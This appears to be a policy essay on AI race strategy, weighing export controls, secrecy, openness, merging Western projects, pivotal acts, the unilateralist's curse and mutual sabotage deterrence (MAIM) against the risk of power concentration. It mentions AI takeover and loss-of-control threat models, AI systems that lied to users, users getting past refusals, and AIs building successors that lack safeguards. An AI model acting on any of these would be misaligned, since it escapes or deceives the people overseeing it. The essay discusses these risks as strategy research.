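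These two accounts are not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. There is also evidence on the other side, such as Victor Shih's view that winning the technology competition matters a great deal to Xi Jinping. A country can also overtake a leader without racing for superintelligence. If American companies stopped for two years while Chinese ones continued at their present pace, China would probably take the lead. The evidence about China's aims therefore supports a short delay better than a long one.

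Many people who warn about China also gain from the warning. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, warned that it would let China take the lead. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips abroad, and Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, draw opposite conclusions from the same race.

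An argument can be correct even if the person making it profits from it. But a company that wants less regulation would warn about China whether or not China was close, so its warning is very weak evidence that China is close.

**Does giving up safety rules produce a lead?** In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that a country should seek an advantage, and asks whether deregulation would provide one. The case for deregulation assumes that it would produce a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows development, and that the extra speed would make the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

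The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which is evidence against a lasting lead. Abiri reports that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment, and compares AI with the car industry, which survived environmental standards. Abiri also argues that deregulation would make it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and later for companies to release AI nobody can control.

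The narrowing performance gap is less decisive than it sounds, since a 2% gap can still mean a lead of months, which might be enough in a fast takeoff. The car industry is also an imperfect comparison, because a carmaker that spends an extra year on safety does not risk letting a competitor take over the world.

Abiri's argument about the cost of rules is stronger. If safety laws add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, abolishing them would hardly widen a lead. It would also remove some of the reasons to expect the leader to use its lead well. However, this argument applies only to abolishing safety rules, and a country could keep them and try to widen its lead by restricting chip exports.

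The "someone worse" argument also applies to both sides. A Chinese official who thinks an American victory would be terrible has the same reason to speed up. If both countries act on the argument, neither gets a wider lead and both have less time for safety work.

### Whose lead does a policy widen?

People often say that a policy "protects the lead" without saying whose lead they mean.

| Policy | Lead of the United States over China | Lead of the top American company over its American rivals |
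|---|---|---|
| Restricting chip exports | Wider, at least at first | Little change |
| Keeping research secret | Wider only if spies fail | Wider |
| Publishing methods or models | Narrower | Narrower |
| Merging American projects | Unclear | No American rivals remain |

### Export controls

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026. A new rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over how to regulate AI chip sales.

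Congress may go further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers are pressing for at least four bills on chip exports. One would give Congress more power over sales, and another would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling.

Export controls widen the lead by slowing the runner-up, which leaves governments more time to prepare than speeding up the leader does. If American companies gain six months by working faster, dangerous AI arrives six months sooner. Setting China back six months widens the lead just as much without changing when American AI arrives.

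However, the controls help the least careful American company as much as the most careful one. They may also make China more hostile, and in the race models of Armstrong and Roussel, hostility gives both sides more reason to take risks.

The effect could also reverse if American pressure speeds up China's shift to its own chips, as Chinese experts predict it could in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Global Times is state-run and has an interest in discouraging controls, but the prediction is plausible because China has already turned down some American chips to help its own industry. Controls are therefore most useful to someone who expects the dangerous period to come before China can make enough good chips, which will probably be in the 2030s.

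### Secrecy

Competitors have a harder time copying a company's research when the company hides it. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that this secrecy would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power. If only a few insiders know what an AI can do, fewer experts can find its faults and fewer people can object to how the company uses it.

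Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay, used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can either way. The Chinese government would probably find out what was happening even if the American public did not. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

One objection is that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so an announcement could give them, or developers of open models, information they would not otherwise have. If so, secrecy widens a company's lead over its American competitors much more than it widens the American lead over China. It also makes it harder for Congress to see what the company is doing. Secrecy is then a bad choice for anyone worried about power grabs, because it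 raises *b* and may not put the foreign rival any further behind.

A company can keep its methods secret and still tell the public what its AI can do, but disclosing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer who overestimates a rival may neglect safety to catch up, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up. In Armstrong's model of two very hostile teams, however, openness about capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 50% when nobody knows how capable either team is to about 67% when everyone does, because a team that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

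Publishing capabilities would therefore not always make a race calmer. The stronger reason to publish them is that governments and voters cannot restrain a leader if they don't know how powerful its AI has become.

### Openness

Openness narrows leads because rivals can use what a developer publishes, and a narrower lead makes it harder to pause. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished AI safe, but its rivals are only one month behind. The developer would lose its lead if it did that work, or if it used a safety method that made its AI much slower, even for a short time.

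Openness also brings more developers close to the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 27% with three developers and 88% with 20.

The main benefit of openness is that a small group would find it harder to keep advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But openness can also improve a small group's chances of making the last discovery. Suppose a small team has a 10% chance of finding any one important idea, and a large company has a 50% chance. If building an AI requires three ideas, the company is 125 times as likely as the team to find them all. If two are already public, the company is only five times as likely to find the third.

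If computing power is the main obstacle instead, publishing every method would favour whoever has the most chips. The United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, so it could keep a national lead even if no American company had any secrets. Openness would then reduce one company's lead over another more than it would reduce the American lead.

Methods published years before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so openness now may do little harm. A developer could publish its research today and stop later, but if it keeps that option, its openness today does not commit it to sharing power when its AI becomes much stronger.

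The case for sharing safety methods is stronger, because they make an accident less likely whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The same approach could make AI safer without requiring anyone to trust the leader. Sharing safety methods would not prevent a power grab, though, and some methods for making AI reliable would also help a tyrant.

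### One Western project or several?

Merging Western AI projects would change the lead more than any of these policies. If the second American company is two months behind the first and China is seven months behind, merging the two companies widens the lead from two months to seven without anyone working faster.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it, and competition sometimes encourages companies to examine each other's systems or publish safety research.

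Combining computing power in one American project could speed it up and give it more time to pause later. But China's response is hard to predict. It might create its own central project, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if the government justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, even with a longer lead.

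Security could also get better or worse. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

Forethought's main objection is that the project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also work more closely with the government. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

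Critics reply that every additional project is another chance for disaster. If each has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe, the total risk is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. Otherwise, projects with safe AI might be able to stop the dangerous one.

The critics make a similar argument about theft. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's AI. If there were three projects and the spies put less effort into attacking each, the chance might fall to 33% per project, but the chance of at least one theft would be about 70%.

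People who favor having several projects answer that one careful developer can help all the others. It might find and share a way to align AI, prove that common training methods are dangerous, or show that a safe approach can make money. Critics doubt that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The 23% figure is also too high if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, five identical projects would carry the same 5% risk as one.

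One defender later became more worried about racing, partly because people kept using AI models that had lied to them. This person still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

Much of the disagreement is over *a*. Forethought's researchers put the chance of an AI takeover below 10%, so a merger could not lower it by more than 10 points. Greenblatt's estimate for a world like today's was about 45%, so a merger could lower it by much more. If *b* is 9 and *h* is 1, a merger that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 points requires a leader who is at least 75% likely to be trustworthy. If it lowers the risk by 20 points, 31% is enough.

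The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than the status quo. Forethought suggests a minimal centralised project that would only train and safety-test models, then give many companies access to models almost as good as its best.

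A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favors a different kind of merger, in which several democracies run a project that could have a long lead without giving one country full control. The United States would have 52% of the votes, which would be enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding countries.

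Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could turn into a world government, which is a reason to take the design seriously. The international version should make *b* smaller, provided that the United States could not ignore the votes. That version could also be slow and bureaucratic, and so might fall behind a competitor. The 2026 note still counts concentrated power as a disadvantage compared with well-regulated private companies.

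### How takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance change the answer

A lead is more useful for seizing power if AI improves quickly or makes attacking easier. In a slow takeoff, a would-be ruler still faces rivals with AI that is nearly as good. If defence is easier than attack, even weaker opponents may be able to protect themselves.

The table gives invented values of *b* for each combination, with the break-even probability in brackets. In every case, *a* stays at 6 and *h* at 1.

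| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | 2 (0.25) | 6 (0.50) |
| Attack is easier | 6 (0.50) | 15 (0.71) |

A leader who is 60% likely to be trustworthy passes in three of the four cases, but fails when takeoff is fast and attack is easier.

In practice, *a* would probably change too. A month of safety work could be worth far more in a fast takeoff, when rivals might otherwise force the leader to hurry. And if attack is easier, having fewer developers near the frontier could prevent more disasters. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *bh* to *a*, so it stays the same if both double, but a mistake about the leader would be twice as harmful.

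The length of the existing lead matters for the same reason. Extending a lead from two months to six might give a careful leader time for its most important tests, while leaving rivals close enough to resist. With *a* at 6, *b* at 2 and *h* at 1, the break-even probability is 0.25. Extending it from one year to two might do less for safety work but add much more to the leader's power. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 12, the break-even probability rises to 0.86. So it can be reasonable to support a longer lead now and oppose extending it further a year later.

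### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better estimates would be most useful. If *q* is 0.6, *a* is 6, *b* is 9 and *h* is 0.5, the wider lead is worth +1.8 points. The table shows the effect of changing each input alone, and leaves out the comparison with the runner-up.

| Input | Range | Value at the low end | Value at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance that the leader is trustworthy | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 | +3.9 |
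| *a*, fall in catastrophe risk | 2 to 12 | −0.6 | +5.4 |
| *b*, rise in power-grab risk | 2 to 20 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| *h*, relative harm of a power grab | 0.1 to 2 | +3.2 | −3.6 |

Any of the four can change the answer from yes to no. With these ranges, *h* matters most and *a* second, but someone less sure about *b* would give it a wider range and might reach a different conclusion.

Evidence can improve the estimates of *q* and *a*. A strategist can study how the leader behaves, how much of its lead it uses for safety work, and whether that work makes its AI safer. *b* is harder to estimate because nobody has yet tried to seize a country with very advanced AI.

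The choice of *h* depends on values as well as evidence. Someone who expects most people to live fairly well under a dictator might choose 0.1, while someone who fears endless persecution might choose 2. In this example, the wider lead stops helping once *h* goes above 1, so a person who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction should oppose the wider lead, even though the leader is more likely than not to be trustworthy.

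## How to decide whether decisive action is justified

A leader that is far enough ahead might be able to stop every other dangerous AI project by force. Deciding whether it should do so is separate from deciding whether other governments should act against a leader they distrust. For example, a leader may have no right to disarm its rivals, but attacking that leader could still be a terrible mistake.

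### The case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act starts from the claim that the ability to build dangerous AI spreads. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep finding better methods, so two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, perhaps five others will be able to. Even if a careful developer refuses to build anything dangerous, the next one may build it. Building only weak, harmless AI does not solve the problem either, because such an AI cannot stop other developers from building a dangerous one.

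On this argument, a careful developer has to act while few others have comparable systems, using its AI for some task large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI. He does not recommend this particular act, but chose it to show roughly how much power the task would take, because he thought the real options were too far outside acceptable politics. He is so pessimistic about what will happen without such an act that he would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

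Yudkowsky thinks that no weak and safe AI could stop every other developer, since any AI able to do so is dangerous in itself. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees but, unlike Yudkowsky, argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that no single institution should attempt it.

### Objections to planning one

Planning a pivotal act can do harm years before anyone could carry it out. Critch expects other laboratories to fear that the planner will destroy the world by mistake, and to race to get ahead of it. The planner also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would someday use an AI against the company because of a different idea of the greater good.

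The argument for a pivotal act also does not show that the leading company has to be the one to stop other dangerous projects, even if someone must. Before the company can carry out such an act, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to officials who doubted the danger. Governments could then act with legal authority. People who make this objection can accept that humanity needs some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but they don't want AI companies to be planning to use it.

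Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. For instance, countries and companies might improve computer security everywhere and, under their own laws, install equipment that could disable computers running rogue AI. Critch thinks trying this is safer than letting one laboratory change the whole world at once, but does not promise that humanity would manage so much coordination.

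In a reply below the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in charge would stay friendly. He suspected the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

This is a fair reply, because a worldwide shutdown system would involve a lot of coercion whoever built it. But the number of parties who can refuse to take part also matters. If a dozen governments each control a piece of the system, a government that turns tyrannical will find it hard to use the whole thing, whereas a company acting alone would not face that obstacle.

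Events since 2022 have strengthened Critch's side. The US government has suspended a frontier model, and members of Congress have proposed a regulator that could block dangerous ones. Yudkowsky himself called for an international moratorium in 2023, writing that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). Such a strike would still be drastic, but governments would decide whether to launch it. No such agreement exists yet, so a supporter of a pivotal act can still argue that politics is too slow.

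The effects of a pivotal act also have to last. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The race would then resume in a more hostile world, unless the company used its AI to stay in control for years. In that case it would be ruling the world, whatever it had intended.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Even a successful act by a well-meaning leader would suddenly leave every other country, company and person with much less power. Some writers on AI safety think this is wrong in itself. They compare a single AI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which can dominate the world and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Everyone else would depend on the project's goodwill, so they would not be free even if it treated them well.

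On this view, gaining influence by persuading people or selling them things is legitimate because they can say no. A coalition of countries would be a better owner of the AI than one company, but it would still need its citizens' consent, which would be hard to get during a fast takeoff.

These writers do not rule out a single project completely, because the alternatives may be worse. They would have more trust in leaders who had looked seriously for another way and admitted there was something wrong with taking so much power.

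A supporter of decisive action can reply that a reckless developer also denies people a say by exposing them to a risk of death without asking them. Stopping that developer could leave everyone with more control over their own lives. This is a much better argument for stopping one dangerous project than for putting the leader in charge of the world.

A rule that only trustworthy leaders should act is unreliable because each leader would apply it to itself, and most people think well of their own motives. Suppose that 60 out of 100 possible leaders are trustworthy, and that 95% of both the trustworthy and the untrustworthy ones believe they are trustworthy. The rule would stop three trustworthy leaders and two untrustworthy ones. Of the 95 who go ahead, 57 would be trustworthy, which is 60%, the same share as before.

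The rule could even make matters worse, because thoughtful people often doubt themselves and fanatics do not. If 60 of 100 leaders are trustworthy, and 80% of them pass their own test while all of the others pass theirs, only 48 of the 88 who go ahead are trustworthy, a drop from 60% to 55%. A leader who wants power can also ignore the rule. Outsiders can do better by looking for evidence of character that is hard to fake, but this helps only if the leader has to wait for their verdict.

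### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every possible actor had excellent motives, one of them might act on a mistaken judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would be good. The most optimistic person's judgment then determines whether it is done.

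Suppose a decisive action would do more harm than good, and five developers could each carry it out. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With *N* actors who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the formula is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

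The opposite mistake is much rarer. If the action would be good and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five reject it only 0.001% of the time. Actors who decide separately will therefore take bad actions more often than they miss good ones.

In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm, and he needed nobody else's agreement to import a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

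Bostrom and colleagues also model each actor's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

An actor can correct for overestimating the benefits of acting by imagining that it is the only one in favour. In that case, it has probably overestimated them more than anyone else. In one version of the model, an actor on its own should act whenever its estimate of the benefits is above 0, but two actors should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. A leader who thinks a decisive action is only slightly better than waiting should therefore not take it if several others could have acted and chose not to.

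### When judgments are correlated

AI developers' judgments are not really independent, because developers hire from the same universities, read the same research and may ask similar AI systems for advice. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that real actors share some of their information, which makes the mathematics much more complicated.

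In this example, each of five actors still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but in the middle column they all share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half.

| | Always independent | Shared half of the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrongly wants to act | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| A majority wrongly wants to act | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

Correlation between the actors' judgments makes it less likely that one will make a mistake the others have avoided, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring. A majority vote among all five almost eliminates the risk of error if they judge independently, but is no better than asking one of them if they all think alike. Some correlation is tolerable, since at the level in the middle column a vote still cuts a single actor's risk of error almost in half.

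### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They can share what they know, correct their estimates or defer to a group decision. They can defer without changing their minds, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. A conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

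A vote among the leading AI companies would be a poor way to decide whether decisive action is justified, because it would leave out the billions of people the decision affects. It would also leave out anyone who decided that the AI was too dangerous to build, so the voters would be unusually confident in the technology. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses who believe they serve the common good. If they defer to one another, their cartel becomes stronger and everyone else is worse off.

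Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because any one member can block a good action. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the action is blocked 41% of the time. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have such a veto. Under a majority or two-thirds vote, neither the most optimistic nor the most pessimistic member can decide alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without permission have often done a lot of good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies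 may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

The objection is much weaker when applied to decisive action. Ellsberg gave the public information, and people could then argue about it and decide what to do. A leader who disarms every rival takes away their ability to respond, so nobody may be able to correct a mistake.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that distrusts a company on its own territory can usually stop it by law, but it has no such authority over a foreign power. For that case, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, a system it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

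*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to defeat even a nuclear power. Other states could not rely on its promises, just as Russia would not be reassured if America said its intentions were peaceful. They would also fear that it might lose control of its AI. They would therefore threaten to disable its AI project before it succeeded, which would give the leading state a reason to hold back.

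Under this system, the leader's character hardly matters, because a benevolent state would face the same threat as a cruel one if it made the same bid. This is useful when outsiders cannot tell the two apart, but it also means they might attack a project that would have done no harm.

The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. States would discuss their red lines, inspect one another's projects and begin with mild responses to give a rival time to stop. They would also avoid making their own projects too hard to sabotage. A precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which, as Barnett and Scher note, limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. They think mutual threats of sabotage may emerge by default.

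### What critics say about it

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and judge that MAIM lacks four of them. A missile launch is an unmistakable red line, while AI improves gradually. Governments can see missiles coming and identify who launched them, but AI projects may be easy to hide and AI attacks hard to trace. All sides understand the rules of nuclear deterrence, but they have no such shared understanding of MAIM. The other three features are uncertain for AI: whether a state could still retaliate after an attack, whether its response would work, and whether anyone could keep control of the technology.

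Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Sabotage would prevent a rival from finishing its project, much as the United States has tried to prevent Iran from building nuclear weapons. A state would therefore not need to survive a first strike or be sure who had attacked it. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but a state still has to recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it.

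The two sides also disagree about vague red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack, without specifying how bad it would have to be, and that no rival has tested them. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in a 2018 US policy review as a problem for MAIM, because China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project if it thought the response could be nuclear. Vague threats can therefore work, but they may protect the leader instead of restraining it.

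Events in 2026 suggest that it would be hard to tell when a project had crossed the recursion line. Even with the company's own data, Anthropic and its outside evaluator METR found it difficult to tell whether AI progress there had doubled. That is a much lower threshold than fully automated research, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less information.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or a rival destroys it. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that keeps going still has a 20% chance of success, which it would give up by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push states towards less alarming methods and force them to spend heavily on protection. The threat is therefore useful for slowing a determined leader, but their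 answer does not show that it would make the leader stop.

David Abecassis of MIRI warns that if an intelligence recursion reached superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains the difference from nuclear weapons with a formula. Let π be the chance that a surprise nuclear attack destroys the enemy's weapons, and *D* the damage if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the attack, it is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

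*D* × (1 − π) / π

If π is 10%, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage of a nuclear war to justify an attack. Enemies therefore have little reason to attack, and countries can wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is dangerous because a leader that can control its superintelligence dominates everyone else, and if it loses control, its rivals share the disaster.

The model helps explain why a state might attack early, but not why the threat of attack would produce a stable peace. It also assumes complete domination, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. If rivals could still defend themselves, waiting is safer than the model implies, and the case for an attack is weaker.

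### How a mistaken belief could start a war

A state that plans to sabotage dangerous projects has to recognise them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is about to surge ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The officials order sabotage and China retaliates. They could also overlook a real breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm and not from more chips. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

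A leader's aims are even harder to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state fortifies its AI project and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a careful leader also has good reasons to protect its AI, such as keeping criminals from stealing it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival wants to dominate it. If 90% of such rivals would fortify their projects, and 60% of peaceful ones would too, seeing the fortifications should raise the estimate only to about 27%, though a frightened government might treat them as proof.

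War could start even if neither side wanted to dominate the other. Suppose a government expects retaliation to do it 30 units of harm if it attacks its rival's AI. If it doesn't attack, it sees a 20% chance that the rival will dominate it, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 20 units, so the government waits. Then it starts to worry that the rival is also afraid and may be making the same calculation. It now sees a separate 15% chance that the rival will strike first, which would do 80 units of harm. This raises the expected harm from waiting to 32 units, so the government attacks.

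This is especially tragic if the race is a trust dilemma, a term Roussel and colleagues use when describing earlier research. In a trust dilemma, only the states' doubts about each other prevent a pause. Existing disputes make these doubts more dangerous. For example, Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals for communication and inspection would help. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger. But their argument supports inspections better than threats of sabotage, because a government that has already planned sabotage can act on a false alarm more quickly.

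A government can also be too relaxed. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects China to follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people there are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China might ignore an American bid for dominance until very late, when it would have fewer options and more reason to panic. A leader can reduce the risk with believable promises of restraint, but only if it makes them before its rivals reach that point.

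### A checklist for decisive action

Five conditions help to decide whether a decisive action is justified without relying on the leader's opinion of itself:

- **Reversibility.** If the action turns out to be a mistake, can others undo it, even if the leader objects?
- **Outside authorization.** Has a body that the leader does not control approved the action, and does it represent the people affected?
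- **Scope.** Does the action stop only the dangerous project, or does it also weaken everyone who could oppose the leader?
- **Time limit.** Does the action end on a fixed date unless outsiders renew it?
- **Cost of waiting.** How much would the danger grow while the leader looked for approval or a milder option, and who besides the leader has checked?

The last condition can conflict with the others. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody acts and 19% if the leader acts alone now. Asking for approval takes three months and adds 2 percentage points of risk. If outsiders agree, joint action lowers the risk to 12%, including the 2 points for the delay. If they refuse, the leader does not act and the risk is 32%. Asking is better than acting alone now if the chance of approval is above 65%.

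If approval is less likely than that, the leader's calculation favours acting alone. The leader should distrust that result, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate is most likely to reach it. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone who loses power. If the danger really is hours away, the leader has a much better case for a brief interruption that outsiders can review than for a permanent change.

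The same conditions apply to a state that wants to act against a leader. Temporarily interrupting one project, after a warning and with other countries' support, is easier to justify than attacking a country's whole AI industry. Waiting may be riskier in this case, because the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. But a state that wants power for itself can also claim that its rival is dangerous, so any state acting against a leader needs outside authorization too.

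A careful company might learn that a foreign developer is about to release an AI nobody can control, and ask a group of governments for permission to interrupt that one system. A power-seeking president in another country might cite the same danger as a reason to shut down every rival.

| Condition | Careful company | Power-seeking president |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The developer keeps its equipment and data and can resume | Rivals cannot rebuild without the president's permission |
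| Outside authorization | Governments vote, and the company accepts the result | The president's own appointees approve |
| Scope | One AI system | All foreign projects, and companies at home that refuse to help |
| Time limit | 90 days, unless the governments renew it | Until the president declares the danger over |
| Cost of waiting | Independent evaluators expect a release within weeks | The president says there are only days left and keeps the evidence secret |

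The company's plan passes if the governments approve it. If they refuse, the company should not go ahead, however trustworthy it is. The president's plan fails all five conditions, even if the president sincerely wants to prevent a disaster.

A cleverer president could copy the company's plan word for word. That would be acceptable if outsiders could enforce the limits, because the president would then gain little beyond stopping a dangerous AI. If the action would make the president strong enough to ignore the 90-day limit, it fails the reversibility test, whatever the plan promises. The careful company's plan would fail for the same reason if it gave the company that much power.

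## How to rely less on the leader's character

Most promises about advanced AI have the same weakness as a 90-day limit on decisive action. The leader would have to keep them after others had lost the power to punish it for breaking them.

Patell and Guest look for promises of restraint that rivals of the United States could still believe.

### Why most promises lose their force

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between two states. The first state, the leader, is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The second state can attack early or wait. If it waits, an aggressive leader can dominate it and gain *V*, but incurs a penalty *m* for breaking its promise not to. Such a leader keeps the promise only if *m* is at least *V*.

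Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader. If breaking a promise would do 20 worth of damage to its reputation, it will break the promise. If the damage would exceed 100, aggressive and restrained leaders will both keep their word, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it can't tell which kind of leader it faces.

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the *power shift* problem. Advanced AI makes dominance more valuable and most penalties less painful. States usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which a dominant state might not care about. Financial penalties would also deter less. If AI let an economy double every year, a forfeit worth 10% of national output today would be worth only 1% of output in a little over three years.

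Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't solve this, because an aggressive leader would pay as well.

The second obstacle is *type shift*, the problem raised earlier that a leader's aims can change. Regular diplomacy helps a little because it keeps giving rivals fresh evidence of those aims. The government could also appoint military leaders who have respected other countries' sovereignty throughout their careers, though nobody has a track record with decisive power.

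### Measures that make abuse harder

A leader could instead give up the ability to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, the United States might ensure that its AI systems cannot design weapons to overwhelm a rival, or that they refuse even when the government asks.

Nobody can offer such a guarantee yet, for several reasons:

- **Refusals are unreliable.** Users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
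- **Rivals would have to check it.** They would need to inspect every advanced system they knew about and also rule out secret ones.
- **Ordinary research can produce weapons.** An AI might help to invent something useful in war, and the military could then use the invention without the AI.
- **AI systems build other AI systems.** A system that refuses to help might still design a successor that agrees.

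To close the last gap, each system would have to refuse to build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. That would make a faulty AI harder to correct, and a tyrant could use the same method to make bad rules permanent.

Patell and Guest also suggest that the leader let others hold its valuable property hostage. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. The leader would then have to seize the chips and defeat the rival at the same time, which is harder than just defeating the rival. But the threat works only if the chips are worth more to the leader than dominance.

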